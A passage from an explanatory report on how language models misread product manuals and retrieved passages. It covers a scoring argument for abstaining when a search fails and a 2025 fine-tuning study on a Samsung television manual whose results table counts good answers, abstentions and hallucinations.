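The stricter prompt only halved these errors. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the usual descriptions, with an average similarity score of 0.80, but it scored 0.33 on the reversed ones and 0.11 on the shuffled ones. The test is harsher than most real manuals because it includes impossible sequences, such as a company confirming an order before receiving it, which a model might treat as mistakes. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the errors resemble overshadowing, except that the correct procedure was in the prompt. The products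 most at risk would be those that break common conventions, and users need the manual most for these.

When a search fails, abstaining is often the best remaining option. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, as in the scoring rules that reward abstention. For the rare menu path, answering every time after retrieval scores 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 on average. A model that detected wrong pages and abstained would score 0.54 − 0.06 = 0.48.

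In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this with a Samsung television manual. They had Llama 3 8B write 416 questions and answers based on 208 sections of the manual, used GPT-4o to correct them, and fine-tuned Llama on the result. For another version, they added 100 examples in which they replaced the right passage with a random one. The reply in these examples names what the user wanted, such as how to select Dynamic mode, and says that the section provided has no information about it.

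Three annotators judged each model's replies to 100 questions, half of them from the customer forum:

| Model | Good answers | Appropriate "I don't know" | Hallucinations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, not fine-tuned | 51 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 56 | 26 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama, fine-tuned with mismatched passages | 60 | 31 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 59 | 29 | 9 | 3 |

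After fine-tuning that included the mismatched passages, 91 of the small model's replies were good answers or appropriate abstentions, up from 75 before fine-tuning. This increase was statistically significant. The model never abstained when the passage contained the answer. Hallucinations fell from 13 to 6, but that could be due to chance, and adding the mismatched passages accounted for only one of the seven fewer hallucinations. Lewis and colleagues counted any claim that wasn't in the manual as a hallucination, even if it was true.

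The training examples were also easier than many real failures. A randomly chosen passage, such as one about video compression for a question about Dynamic mode, is plainly irrelevant. A model trained only on random mismatches may not learn to reject a page that looks right, such as one about Dynamic mode on last year's television.
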